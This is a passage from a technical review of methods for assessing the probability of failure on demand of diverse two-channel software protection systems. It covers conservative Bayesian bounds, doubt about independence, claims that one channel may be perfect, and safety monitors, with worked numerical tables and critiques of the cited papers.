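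A prior can also look more cautious than it is. Kristiansen examined an earlier method for single components by Cukic, Smidts and their colleagues, in which the assessor gives only a 1% probability to a pfd below 10⁻⁴. With this prior, 6,831 failure-free tests are enough to raise the probability to 99%, compared with about 46,050 for the classical method. So few tests are enough because the method spreads the other 99% evenly over all pfds from 10⁻⁴ to 1. Nearly all of that probability falls on components that fail more than once in 100 demands, which a short failure-free test largely rules out. Kristiansen found that more realistic priors required many more tests.

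For pairs, Kristiansen proposes that experts rate evidence such as the similarity of the development methods and the separation of the teams on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings then either adjust the mean and variance of the prior or stand for an equivalent number of tests and coincident failures. Kristiansen had not validated these procedures when the thesis appeared. To see whether measurable features of the code could also help, Kristiansen and colleagues studied programs submitted to an online programming competition. Among reasonably mature programs, pairs that differed greatly in measures such as size and vocabulary had a probability of coincident failure close to zero, but pairs with similar measurements could have either a high or a low probability.

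## Making a claim from a few stated beliefs about dependence

The Bayesian methods described so far need a complete prior, which for a logged pair means a joint distribution over three unknown pfds. Few assessors can state one, but most can make a single statement such as "I am 90% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻³". Conservative Bayesian inference starts from one or two such statements. The assessor considers every prior that agrees with them, updates each on the test results, and claims only the least favourable result.

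### One belief about one channel

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) took the problem in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* from the licensing of Sizewell B. The original requirement for the software-based primary system was a pfd of 10⁻⁴, but the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence gave enough confidence in that figure. A review of the plant's whole safety case then showed that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because a stronger claim could be made for the secondary system. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that people were fairly confident of 10⁻⁴, so 10⁻³ was cautious enough to treat as the true pfd. Bishop and colleagues asked when this reasoning is justified.

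Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a channel's pfd is below 10⁻³ and will say nothing more. Infinitely many priors agree with this. To find the one with the highest mean, move each part of the probability to the worst place the statement allows. The 90% lies somewhere between 0 and 10⁻³, so put all of it at 10⁻³. The other 10% lies between 10⁻³ and 1, so put all of it at 1. The result is a two-point prior with a mean of 0.9 × 10⁻³ + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.101. In general, if d is the doubt that the pfd is below a limit y, the mean is at most

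y × (1 − d) + d

The assessor can claim this limit, which can never be lower than the doubt. To use 10⁻³ as the true pfd based on a belief in 10⁻⁴, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in that belief.

Successful tests quickly improve the claim and change which prior is the worst. A channel with a pfd of 1 would fail the first demand, so one success rules it out and lowers the mean pfd under the previously worst prior to only 10⁻³. The worst prior then puts the 10% probability on a pfd low enough to have a fair chance of passing the test but high enough to raise the mean. The table shows this for 100 successes.

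| Pfd that receives the 10% | Mean before testing | Chance of 100 successes at that pfd | Mean after 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.101 | 0 | 1.00 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.1 | 0.0109 | 0.00003 | 1.00 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.0113 | 0.0020 | 0.32 | 1.39 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.002 | 0.0011 | 0.82 | 1.09 × 10⁻³ |

The third row is the worst case. Bishop and colleagues prove that a two-point prior gives the highest mean after any number of successes. Spreading the 90% or the 10% over several values cannot raise the mean above what the best-chosen single values give. One point stays at y. The other, z, is the value that maximises the posterior mean after N successes:

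[y(1 − y)ᴺ(1 − d) + z(1 − z)ᴺd] / [(1 − y)ᴺ(1 − d) + (1 − z)ᴺd]

The denominator is the probability of N successes under the two-point prior, and the numerator weights each of the two pfds by its share of that probability. At the maximum, z is about 1/N higher than the mean itself. The worst channel that could still have passed is thus one that would fail about once in a test of that length. Once N is large, the bound is close to

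y + c/N

where c depends only on the doubt. It is 0.039 for a doubt of 10%, 0.019 for 5% and 0.0037 for 1%.

In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that a pfd is below 5 × 10⁻⁴. Before testing, the expert can claim a mean no better than 1.05 × 10⁻². Fifty successes reduce it to 5.7 × 10⁻⁴, but no number of successes can bring it below 5 × 10⁻⁴, because the worst prior puts no probability on lower values. Most experts would find this too cautious after a very long run of successes. To claim a lower mean, the expert has to state a further belief, either about some smaller pfd or about the chance that the channel has no faults at all. People are known to be poor at judging the very small probabilities involved in beliefs about a smaller pfd.

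### Doubt that the pair is as good as independent

Littlewood and Povyakalo applied the same reasoning to the dependence between two channels because they wanted a rigorous replacement for multiplying padded channel figures. Their assessor states one probability, the confidence that the pair is "not worse than independence", meaning that its pfd is no larger than pfdA × pfdB. The doubt d is the probability that it is larger.

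Assume for now that the assessor knows both channels' pfds. The pair's pfd then has a probability of 1 − d of being somewhere between 0 and pfdA × pfdB. With probability d it is higher than the product, but it can be no higher than the pfd of the better channel. Moving each part to the top of its range gives

mean pfd of the pair ≤ pfdA × pfdB × (1 − d) + min(pfdA, pfdB) × d

For the invented pair, a doubt of 0.1 gives 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴, or about 10⁻⁵. This is ten times the target, and more than 99% of it comes from the second term. A doubt of 0.01 gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is slightly above the target. Without any testing, the pair meets its target only if the doubt is at most 0.009.

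After N demands without a failure of the pair, the formula for one channel applies again, with pfdA × pfdB in place of y. The only other change is that z cannot exceed the pfd of the better channel. The table shows how the bound for the invented pair falls, for a doubt of 0.1.

| Demands without failure of the pair | Worst pfd if the pair is worse than independent | Bound on the mean pfd |
|---|---|---|
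| 0 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 43,667 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The pair needs 43,667 demands to reach its target. With a doubt of 0.05 it would need about 21,100, and with a doubt of 0.01 only 1,055. The 43,667-demand campaign is about as long as the one planned for the protection system at Hinkley Point C, but here the tests have to run both channels together.

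The limit on the bound is now 10⁻⁷, the figure for independent channels. Littlewood and Povyakalo chose independence as the reference point because engineers already argue about it, but the mathematics also works for any other multiple of the product. An assessor who expects modest dependence might instead state 95% confidence that the pair is no more than five times worse than independent. The limit for the invented pair would then be 5 × 10⁻⁷, and reaching the target would take about 38,000 demands.

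### The largest doubt that a claim can bear

A regulator can run the calculation backwards. Given the channels' pfds, the length of the test and the claim P for the pair, the regulator finds the largest doubt for which the claim still holds:

largest doubt = 1 / (1 + [(z − P) / (P − y)] × [(1 − z) / (1 − y)]ᴺ)

Here y is again pfdA × pfdB, and z is the smaller of (1 + NP)/(N + 1) and the pfd of the better channel. If the assessor's doubt is larger than the result, the regulator rejects the claim.

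The table gives the largest doubt for a claim of 10⁻⁶. The last column shows what would change if channel B were ten times better.

| Demands without failure of the pair | Largest doubt for the invented pair | Largest doubt if channel B's pfd were 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 50,000 | 0.113 | 0.124 |
| 100,000 | 0.211 | 0.229 |

The two columns are nearly the same, which is evidence against using padding to cover dependence. If the figure for channel B is ten times more pessimistic than it needs to be, the product of the two pfds is a tenth of what the engineers claim. But this padding allows for hardly any extra doubt, because the doubt concerns cases in which the product is irrelevant. Testing the pair allows for far more doubt than padding does.

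Littlewood and Povyakalo consider this reverse calculation the most convincing use of their method. A regulator who hears that the claims for the two channels are pessimistic, and that the pair has passed 10,000 tests, can reply that the claim for the pair still requires 97.6% confidence that the channels do no worse than independent ones. The engineers must then defend that figure or withdraw the claim. Littlewood and Povyakalo tentatively suggest that the last entry in the table seems reasonable. It combines a modest claim of 10⁻⁴ for each channel, 100,000 tests of the pair, and a doubt of up to 23%.

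### Why unequal channels help

The second term of the bound depends only on the better channel. If one channel improves and the other gets worse by the same factor, the product stays the same but the second term shrinks. The table compares three pairs that would all have a pfd of 10⁻⁷ if their channels failed independently. The last three columns show how many failure-free demands are needed for a claim of 10⁻⁶.

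| Pfds of the two channels | Bound before testing, d = 0.1 | Demands, d = 0.1 | Demands, d = 0.05 | Demands, d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 43,667 | 21,100 | 1,055 |
| 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 43,667 | 18,500 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10,642 | 0 | 0 |

With a doubt of 0.1, the pair in the second row needs as many tests as the invented pair, even though its bound starts three times lower. After 43,667 successes, the worst pfd the pair could plausibly have is 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, so the better channel's limit of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ no longer matters. For the same reason, the advantage of unequal channels almost disappears in long campaigns. After 100,000 demands, the largest acceptable doubt is 0.211 for the first pair and 0.212 for the third.

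The advantage also depends on justifying a pfd of 10⁻⁵ for a single channel. Doing so by testing at 99% confidence would take about 460,000 demands, far more than would be saved in testing the pair. As Littlewood and Povyakalo point out, engineers build redundant systems to get high reliability from channels that are only moderately reliable.

### A conservative mean is not a confidence bound

The worst prior for the mean is not the worst for every question about the same pair, so a figure that is conservative as a mean may be optimistic when used to answer a different question. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, call this conservatism "relative, not absolute".

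Salako and Zhao, for example, look for the prior that gives the lowest posterior confidence that a pfd is below some value. We can do the same for the invented pair after 43,667 failure-free demands, with a doubt of 0.1 and a target pfd of 10⁻⁶. To find the lowest confidence that the pair meets the target, we put the doubtful 10% just above 10⁻⁶. A pair with that pfd would pass the test about 96% of the time, so passing is only weak evidence against it. The test therefore raises the assessor's guaranteed confidence in the target only from 90% to 90.3%, although it cuts the bound on the mean pfd tenfold. At 99% confidence, the assessor can claim only that the pfd is below 5.5 × 10⁻⁵.

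Littlewood and Povyakalo blur this distinction in their first example. Both channels have a pfd of 10⁻³, the doubt is 0.1, and the pair passes 2,000 tests, which gives a bound on the mean of 2.06 × 10⁻⁵. They call this considerably better than the 99% confidence bound for a system about which only the test results are known, which they give as 2.65 × 10⁻³. (The usual formula, ln(100)/2,000, gives 2.3 × 10⁻³.) But the first figure bounds a mean and the second is a confidence bound, so the apparent hundredfold improvement compares two different measures.

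| After 2,000 failure-free demands | Mean pfd | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of the pair (uniform prior for the mean) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Channel pfds of 10⁻³ and a doubt of 0.1 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ |

The stated belief improves the mean by a factor of about 24. It does not improve the 99% bound, which is still 10⁻³, the pfd of either channel alone.

They also report that, for the two-point prior that maximises the mean, the test raises the assessor's confidence in "not worse than independence" from 90% to over 96%. If all the assessor's doubt were about pairs only slightly worse than independent, the same 2,000 successes would leave the confidence at 90%.

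The mean is still the right measure for a plant's risk analysis, but a regulator who asks for 99% confidence needs a different calculation.

### Uncertain channels and recorded failures

The derivation treats the channels' pfds as known. Littlewood and Povyakalo suggest calculating a conservative mean for each channel by the method of Bishop and colleagues, and using those means as if they were the true pfds. This would require little testing. For example, an assessor who is 90% confident that channel A's pfd is below 5 × 10⁻⁵ could claim a mean of 10⁻⁴ after about 790 failure-free demands.

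However, the result for the pair may no longer be conservative, because doubts about the channels and doubts about their overlap can be correlated. Suppose there is a 1% chance that channel A's pfd is really 10⁻³, the same as B's. Its mean rises only to 1.09 × 10⁻⁴, and with a doubt of 0.1 about the overlap, the formula gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the pair before testing. In the worst case, though, channel A is bad only when the overlap is also bad, perhaps because both teams worked from the same faulty requirements. The pair then has a 1% chance of a pfd of 10⁻³ and a 9% chance of a pfd of 10⁻⁴, for a mean of 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. An assessor who wants a guaranteed bound has to state how the two kinds of doubt are related, which means specifying part of the joint prior that the method was meant to avoid.

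The update also ignores failures of only one channel. In 43,667 demands, channel A should fail about 4 times and channel B about 44. If A failed 20 times and B worked each time, A's pfd would appear to be nearly five times the assumed value, yet the method would still give 10⁻⁶ for the pair. Popov (2021) makes this objection to black-box methods in general in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*. Popov also doubts that asking for beliefs about the pair alone saves the expert much work, since the expert can reach such beliefs only by privately combining what is known about the channels.

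Littlewood and Povyakalo accept that the model should use channel results where testers have them. They expect that seeing one channel respond correctly when the other fails would increase confidence in the pair. They defend the simpler version for some shutdown systems, in which the preferred channel acts first and nobody finds out whether the other would have responded.

A failure of both channels on the same demand has a more drastic effect. Salako and Muhammad derived the worst prior for a single system when the assessor has stated probabilities for any number of pfd ranges and the test may include failures. They found that with only two ranges, one failure can make the worst-case answer useless, however many successes accompany it. The same reasoning applies to a pair. The favourable 90% of the probability could all lie at a pfd of exactly 0, which one coincident failure rules out. The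 unfavourable 10% could then all lie at the better channel's pfd. For the invented pair, one coincident failure in a million demands would therefore raise the bound to 10⁻⁴, ten times its value before any testing, and no later run of successes could lower it. To avoid this, the assessor must state at least one more belief, such as a probability that the pair's pfd is between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷.

Testers would normally correct the fault and start again. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more conservative to keep the old record, count the failure, and assume the correction changed nothing. In one of their examples, the assessor wants a 99% probability that a system will handle its next 46 demands. The table gives the total number of demands this takes under a uniform prior, and under the worst prior that gives the same probabilities as the uniform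 prior to three ranges divided at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴.

| Failures seen | Total demands, uniform prior | Total demands, worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

The uniform prior is one of the priors that agree with the three stated probabilities, so the difference between the columns is the effect of not trusting its exact shape. The columns differ by a factor of about ten when there are no failures and five when there are nine.

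### Where a value for the doubt could come from

The bound for the pair is roughly proportional to d until testing has gone on for some time, so the method depends on whether anyone can justify the value of d. Engineers who put a number on their confidence in independence support it with detailed knowledge of the designs and how the teams built them. Littlewood and Povyakalo are not sure that the same evidence would support a probability for "not worse than independence", or that such a probability would be more than a guess.

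One piece of data comes from Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs. A statistical test did not reject "not worse than independence" for 139 of 162 pairs, which suggests a doubt of about 0.14 for a pair chosen at random. This support is weak, since a test can fail to reject a hypothesis simply because the programs failed too rarely to show a difference, and the programmers did not work under the conditions of a safety-critical project.

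The answer also depends on which pairs one counts. In Ron and colleagues' repetition with AI coding agents, 154 of the 210 pairs in which both programs had failed showed positive correlation, which would suggest a doubt of 0.73. Counting all 1,128 pairs of the 48 programs, including those in which one program never failed, lowers the figure to 0.14. The higher figure is more relevant to an assessor who has just claimed pfds of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ for two channels, because programs with those pfds do fail. Even with a doubt of 0.5, the invented pair would need about 309,000 failure-free demands to reach its target.

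Later work uses beliefs of a similar form in cases where there may be better evidence for them. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues) considers an operator who replaces an old system with one thought to be better, and combines evidence from the old system with tests of the new one. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends this to more general claims of improvement. The assessor again states a probability that an unknown pfd is no higher than a reference value, but here the old system's record provides evidence about the reference. An operator replacing one diverse pair with another could use the approach by treating each pair as a single system. The gain would be small for a protection system, which meets too few real demands in its lifetime to support a claim near 10⁻⁶.

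Littlewood and Povyakalo also suggest that, in industries that have built many similar pairs, an assessor could calculate the largest doubt that each earlier safety case could tolerate and use the smallest of these values for the new pair. The new assessment would then be at least as strict as the earlier ones. But this relies on the earlier judgements having been right, and *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong an assessment made before operation can be. For a protection system, years of safe operation would not show whether the judgements were right. With one demand a year, a pair with a pfd of 10⁻⁵, ten times worse than its claim, would have a 99.96% chance of running for 40 years without a failure.

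## Claiming that one channel may contain no faults

The methods described so far treat both channels as fallible, so the assessor always has to say something about how often they fail together. Littlewood and Rushby found a way round this for pairs in which one channel is so simple that it may have no faults at all. Instead of asking how often channel B fails, the assessor asks how likely it is that B could ever fail. This is B's probability of non-perfection, or pnp. If pfdA is channel A's pfd and pnpB is channel B's pnp, then

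pfd of the pair ≤ pfdA × pnpB

A channel is perfect if it would never fail, however many demands it received. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the word "correct" because a program that is correct according to its written requirements can still fail to protect the plant if those requirements are wrong. They also leave out hardware failures, which they say are easy to add. The idea came from Sizewell B, where the secondary system was simple enough that its design might have been free of faults.

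Channel B of the invented pair does not qualify, because a channel with a pfd of 10⁻³ certainly has faults. If a much simpler channel with a pnp of 10⁻² replaces it, the bound for the pair is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶, which just meets the target.

### Why the two numbers can be multiplied

On a randomly chosen demand, there are four possible situations.

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
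| A succeeds | Pair succeeds | Pair succeeds |
| A fails | Pair succeeds | Pair may fail |

The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. If B is imperfect, how often the pair fails depends on how much the channels' failures overlap, which nobody knows. Littlewood and Rushby therefore assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails on every demand that A fails on. The pair's pfd is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.

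These two events are independent because whether B contains a fault is a fixed property of the program, the same for every demand. Learning that B is imperfect therefore does not change the probability that A fails on the next demand, so the probability of both events is the product of their probabilities.

Counting gives the same answer. Suppose B's developers could have produced any of 100 equally likely programs, one of them imperfect, and A fails on 100 of a million equally likely demands. There are 100 million combinations of a program and a demand. The pair can fail only when the imperfect program receives a demand that A fails on, which is 100 of those combinations, or one in a million.

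The argument does not work for two ordinary channels, because whether B fails depends on the demand. The assessor would therefore also need the covariance between the two difficulty functions. In Littlewood and Rushby's model, hard demands can still cause both channels to fail, but the assumption about an imperfect B already covers the worst case.

The bound is an average over the programs that B's developers might have produced. The pair never fails if the finished channel B is perfect, but it may be no better than channel A if B is imperfect. For the modified pair, the claim of 10⁻⁶ combines a 99% chance that the pfd is 0 with a 1% chance that it is as high as 10⁻⁴. A pnp of 10⁻² therefore cannot give a regulator 99.9% confidence that this particular pair has a pfd below 10⁻⁶.

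### How dependence comes back

In practice the assessor has only beliefs about pfdA and pnpB. As with two uncertain pfds, multiplying the means gives the right answer only if those beliefs are independent, and Littlewood and Rushby point out that they may not be. For example, if A fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so become less confident that B has no faults.

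Suppose the assessor sees a 1% chance of such a misunderstanding. If there is no misunderstanding, A has a pfd of 10⁻⁴ and B has a pnp of 1%. If there is one, these rise to 10⁻² and 50%. Multiplying the two means gives 3.0 × 10⁻⁶, but the correct mean of the product is 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, 17 times as high.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that only concerns common to both channels should link the assessor's beliefs in this way. Knowing that A struggles with some kinds of demand is no reason to doubt a proof that covers every demand B could receive. They therefore put all the common concerns into one number, C, the probability of a fault in the shared requirements or mechanisms. They assume that such a fault makes the pair fail on every demand, which gives

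pfd of the pair ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

PA and PB are the assessor's mean values for pfdA and pnpB if there is no common fault. When C is small, C + PA × PB is a simpler and slightly more cautious bound. The first row of the table is Littlewood and Rushby's example.

| PA | PB | C | Bound for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
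| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

The second row shows the modified pair. Its bound is 11 times the target, and more than 90% of that bound comes from C. Reducing B's pnp a hundredfold, as in the third row, lowers the bound by only 9%. To bring the bound down to 10⁻⁶, the assessor would need to justify a value of C below 10⁻⁶ and a pnp somewhat below 10⁻².

Littlewood and Rushby think 10⁻⁷ could be plausible for C, because the channels share little equipment and the whole safety case is built around their common safety requirements. To be cautious, they suggest 10⁻⁵, drawing on regulators' claim limits. Even 10⁻⁵ is a bold claim if we take the definition literally, because an assessor who puts the chance of a fault in a very simple program at one in 100 would have to put the chance of a fault in the requirements behind both programs at only one in 100,000.

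The figure is easier to defend if the assessor does not assume that a common fault makes the pair fail on every demand. The pair never fails more often than A does, so C can be the probability of a common fault multiplied by the pfd that A would have if there were one. For example, a 1% chance of a common fault that would give A a pfd of 10⁻³ makes C equal to 10⁻⁵. Tests of A can support the pfd of 10⁻³ only if the people who decide the expected results have not misunderstood the requirements in the same way.

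### Evidence that a channel is perfect

Realistic testing can support a pfd down to about 10⁻⁴ for channel A. Littlewood and Rushby would support a claim about B's pnp with a simple design, a formal specification that captures the safety requirements, a machine-checked proof that the program meets the specification, and tests without failures. They consider pnp values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible but acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities.

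A proof does not reduce the pnp to zero. It may cover an abstract design but not the code that runs, or the code but not the sensors and actuators. The specification or the proof tool may also be wrong. The assessor's pnp has to include all these possibilities, and the assessor has to judge it before anyone finds a fault. If the final tests or analysis reveal a fault, the claim no longer holds, and Littlewood and Rushby say that the whole channel must then be replaced.

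Testing alone is weak evidence of perfection because a program with very rare failures will pass almost any test. Suppose an assessor gives B a 10% chance of being imperfect, and B then handles 4,605 demands without failing. The pnp falls to 0.1% if an imperfect B would have a pfd of 10⁻³, but only to 9.6% if it would have a pfd of 10⁻⁵.

Littlewood and Rushby are more hopeful about experience with aircraft software. Regulators accept software developed to the highest levels of assurance for functions that must fail less than once in a billion hours, and the operating record so far supports that decision. Littlewood and Rushby interpret the development process as producing evidence that the software may be perfect. But a good operating record cannot distinguish a perfect program from one that fails very rarely, and the aircraft record comes from programs much more complex than channel B.

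### False alarms and monitors

A second channel that may be perfect also limits the number of needless shutdowns it adds. Littlewood and Rushby give this bound:

rate of false alarms ≤ FA + FB × pnpF

FA is channel A's rate of false alarms, pnpF is the probability that B has a fault that could cause one, and FB is the rate at which B would raise false alarms if it had such a fault. If a faulty B would shut the plant down needlessly once in ten years and pnpF is 10⁻², B adds an average of one needless shutdown per 1,000 years. The rarity of demands does not limit false alarms, because a channel that checks its sensors many times a second has many opportunities to raise one.

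The same reasoning applies to systems that have to keep running, such as those that control an aircraft. One channel does all the work, and a simple monitor raises an alarm if that channel breaks a safety rule, so that other equipment or the crew can take over. The rate of undetected unsafe failures is at most

M + F × pnpM

where F is the working channel's failure rate, pnpM is the probability that the monitor could miss such a failure, and M covers the equipment they share, such as sensors. A working channel that fails once in 100,000 hours, with a monitor whose pnp is 10⁻³, would have an undetected failure no more than once in 100 million hours, plus M. Littlewood and Rushby consider 10⁻³ a modest claim for a monitor.

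The monitor introduces a new risk of false alarms. If an alarm only sends the pilots to a checklist, a modest claim about the monitor is enough. If a needless alarm would be dangerous, the probability that the monitor has a fault that causes false alarms might have to be about 10⁻⁶. Failure-free tests that limit the rate of false alarms from a faulty monitor could relax this requirement to about 10⁻³.

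A monitor with no faults can still cause a failure if the rule it checks is wrong. In 1997, the crew of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had worked as specified, but its rule classed the aircraft's rapid rolling, which was real, as physically implausible. The monitor therefore treated a data connection as faulty and reset it.

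In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfer was giving the right commands, but they never reached the pumps. A separate unit detected the low fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a monitor should check a rule taken directly from the safety case, such as how fuel should be distributed among the tanks. Such a monitor would have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight.

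### Claims from limited beliefs

The common-cause term C covers both real common faults and any link between the assessor's beliefs about A and B. In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) find bounds that hold however those beliefs are related, so C only needs to cover real common faults.

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pfdA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that pnpB is below 10⁻². Multiplying these two limits gives 10⁻⁷. The product of pfdA and pnpB can exceed 10⁻⁷ only if at least one of the two statements is wrong, and the probability of that is at most 5% + 5%. The assessor can therefore be at least 90% confident that the bound for the pair is below 10⁻⁷. The pfd in this claim is still an average over the programs that B's developers might have produced.

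The mean is much harder to bound. All of the 5% doubt about A could coincide with the 5% doubt about B. In that case A might always fail and B might be certain to be imperfect, so the mean could be as high as 0.05. The bound is much lower if the assessor is also certain that pfdA is no higher than 10⁻³ and pnpB no higher than 10⁻¹. Littlewood and Povyakalo give 10⁻⁵ for this case, but this contains an arithmetic error, and their formula gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁶.

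Another of their results is unsafe. If the assessor adds to the original two statements only that the mean of pfdA is at most 10⁻⁵ and the mean of pnpB is at most 10⁻², their upper bound on the pair's mean pfd is 2 × 10⁻⁶. However, those beliefs allow a chance of nine in a million that A always fails and B is certain to be imperfect, which alone contributes 9 × 10⁻⁶ to the pair's mean. The safe bound is 10⁻⁵, the same as the bound on channel A's mean.

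Littlewood and Povyakalo also give a rule for assessors who prefer to multiply figures with a safety margin added. If the assessor adds to each mean one standard deviation of the belief about it, the product is at least as high as the pair's mean pfd, however the two beliefs depend on each other. With means of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², and standard deviations equal to the means, the product is 4 × 10⁻⁶. The rule works because one of the numbers is a pnp, and it gives no such guarantee when both are pfds.

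### Nearly perfect channels

A channel that fails once in a billion demands is imperfect, so the basic model treats it as useless. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, avoid this by calling a channel "quasi-perfect" if its pfd is no higher than some very small value ε. Let q be the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. Then

pfd of the pair ≤ ε × (1 − q) + pfdA × q

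If B is quasi-perfect, the pair fails no more often than B does, so its pfd is at most ε. Otherwise the calculation again gives B no credit. For the modified pair, with q = 10⁻² and ε = 10⁻⁷, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶.

One way to choose ε is to require a high probability that the channel never fails in its lifetime. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a reactor protection channel that meets about 100 demands in 50 years. For 99% confidence that it handles them all, ε should be about 10⁻⁴. That would be far too high for the invented pair, because ε goes directly into the bound, so a target of 10⁻⁶ requires an ε below 10⁻⁶.

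The advantage of quasi-perfection is that tests can provide evidence for it. Zhao and colleagues found earlier that if an assessor states only a few beliefs, even an unlimited number of successes may not raise the guaranteed probability of perfection, because the remaining doubt could all be about programs that fail too rarely for tests to reveal it. Under quasi-perfection, such programs count as good enough.

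The table compares the two approaches in one of their examples, where ε is 10⁻⁶. The assessor is 95% sure of each of three claims: that channel A's pfd is below 10⁻⁴, that at least 90% of the programs B's developers might produce are perfect, and a third about the share of clearly bad programs. The confidence in the results is therefore at least 85%.

| Failure-free demands on B | Bound for the pair, using perfection | Bound for the pair, using quasi-perfection |
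|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Quasi-perfection gives the better result only in the last row. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it helps when the number of demands exceeds 1/ε, which is a million here. But ten million successes would already support a pfd of 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ for channel B alone, with 99% confidence and no assumptions about how its developers work. In this example, quasi-perfection helps only when the assessor has little need of it. Because both bounds are conservative, an assessor can calculate both and use the lower one.

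Besides testing the program itself, an assessor might use the operating experience of earlier, similar systems. Zhao and colleagues had also begun to study what this could add, and published work on it in 2018. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about what share of a supplier's products are perfect (a uniform prior), and then learns that m earlier products were all perfect. The pnp of the next one is 1/(m + 2), so a pnp of 10⁻² would take 98 earlier products. Few suppliers of protection systems have built so many. The assessor would also know only that the earlier products had not failed yet, and would have to argue that the new product was of the same kind.

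### Popov's criticism

In 2021, Popov examined Bayesian updating under Littlewood and Rushby's assumptions and compared black-box with clear-box updating. Those assumptions imply an odd prior in which channel B is either perfect or no better than channel A.

If B fails on a demand that A handles, B is certainly imperfect. Under the model's assumptions, the pair is then no better than A, and clear-box updating gives this result. A black-box assessor sees only that the pair succeeded, so the same failure makes the assessor more confident that the pair is perfect.

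Black-box updating can also be too optimistic when neither channel fails. In Popov's example, B has a 50% chance of being perfect, A's pfd has a mean of about 10⁻³, and the pair handles 5,000 demands. A black-box assessor reasons that an imperfect pair would probably have failed, and raises the probability of perfection to about 86%. But if A never failed, the test didn't show whether B would work when A fails.

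In the most pessimistic version of the prior, an imperfect B has the same faults as A. A test in which A never fails is then equally likely whether or not B is perfect, so the probability that B is perfect stays at 50%. Popov states that this probability always rises after such a test, but the paper's own formulas leave it unchanged in this case. The pair's mean pfd still falls, because the test is evidence that A is reliable.

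The strangest result occurs when A fails once and B succeeds. The model assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so under the model this single observation proves that B is perfect and that the pair will never fail. In the Bayesian calculation, this outcome has zero probability if B is imperfect, so the assessor's probability that B is imperfect falls to zero, however high it was before.

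A realistic update would be much smaller. If an imperfect B would fail on half of the demands that A fails on, one success by B reduces a pnp of 1% to about 0.5%. Assuming that an imperfect B is useless makes the bound pessimistic before any testing, but it greatly overstates the evidence from B's success.

Popov concludes that this combination of perfection and conservatism is too brittle to be convincing, but does not think the problems are unavoidable. The 2012 model already contains part of an answer, because Littlewood and Rushby apply their bound to beliefs that take account of all the evidence. An assessor can update those beliefs on the full record of both channels, using a realistic view of how an imperfect B might behave, and wait until the final calculation to assume that an imperfect B is useless. One failure of A then no longer proves anything about B. However, the assessor must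 state how often an imperfect B would fail along with A, which the method was designed to avoid.

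## Using evidence from diverse off-the-shelf products

If a designer builds a pair from off-the-shelf products, an assessor can learn something about their shared faults and failures before anyone tests the pair. Users have reported faults in each product, and researchers have run some products side by side. Lists of shared faults are easier to obtain than side-by-side test results, but they do not show how often two products fail together. Testing several products on the same demands does show this, but only for the mix of demands in the test.

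### Counting shared faults

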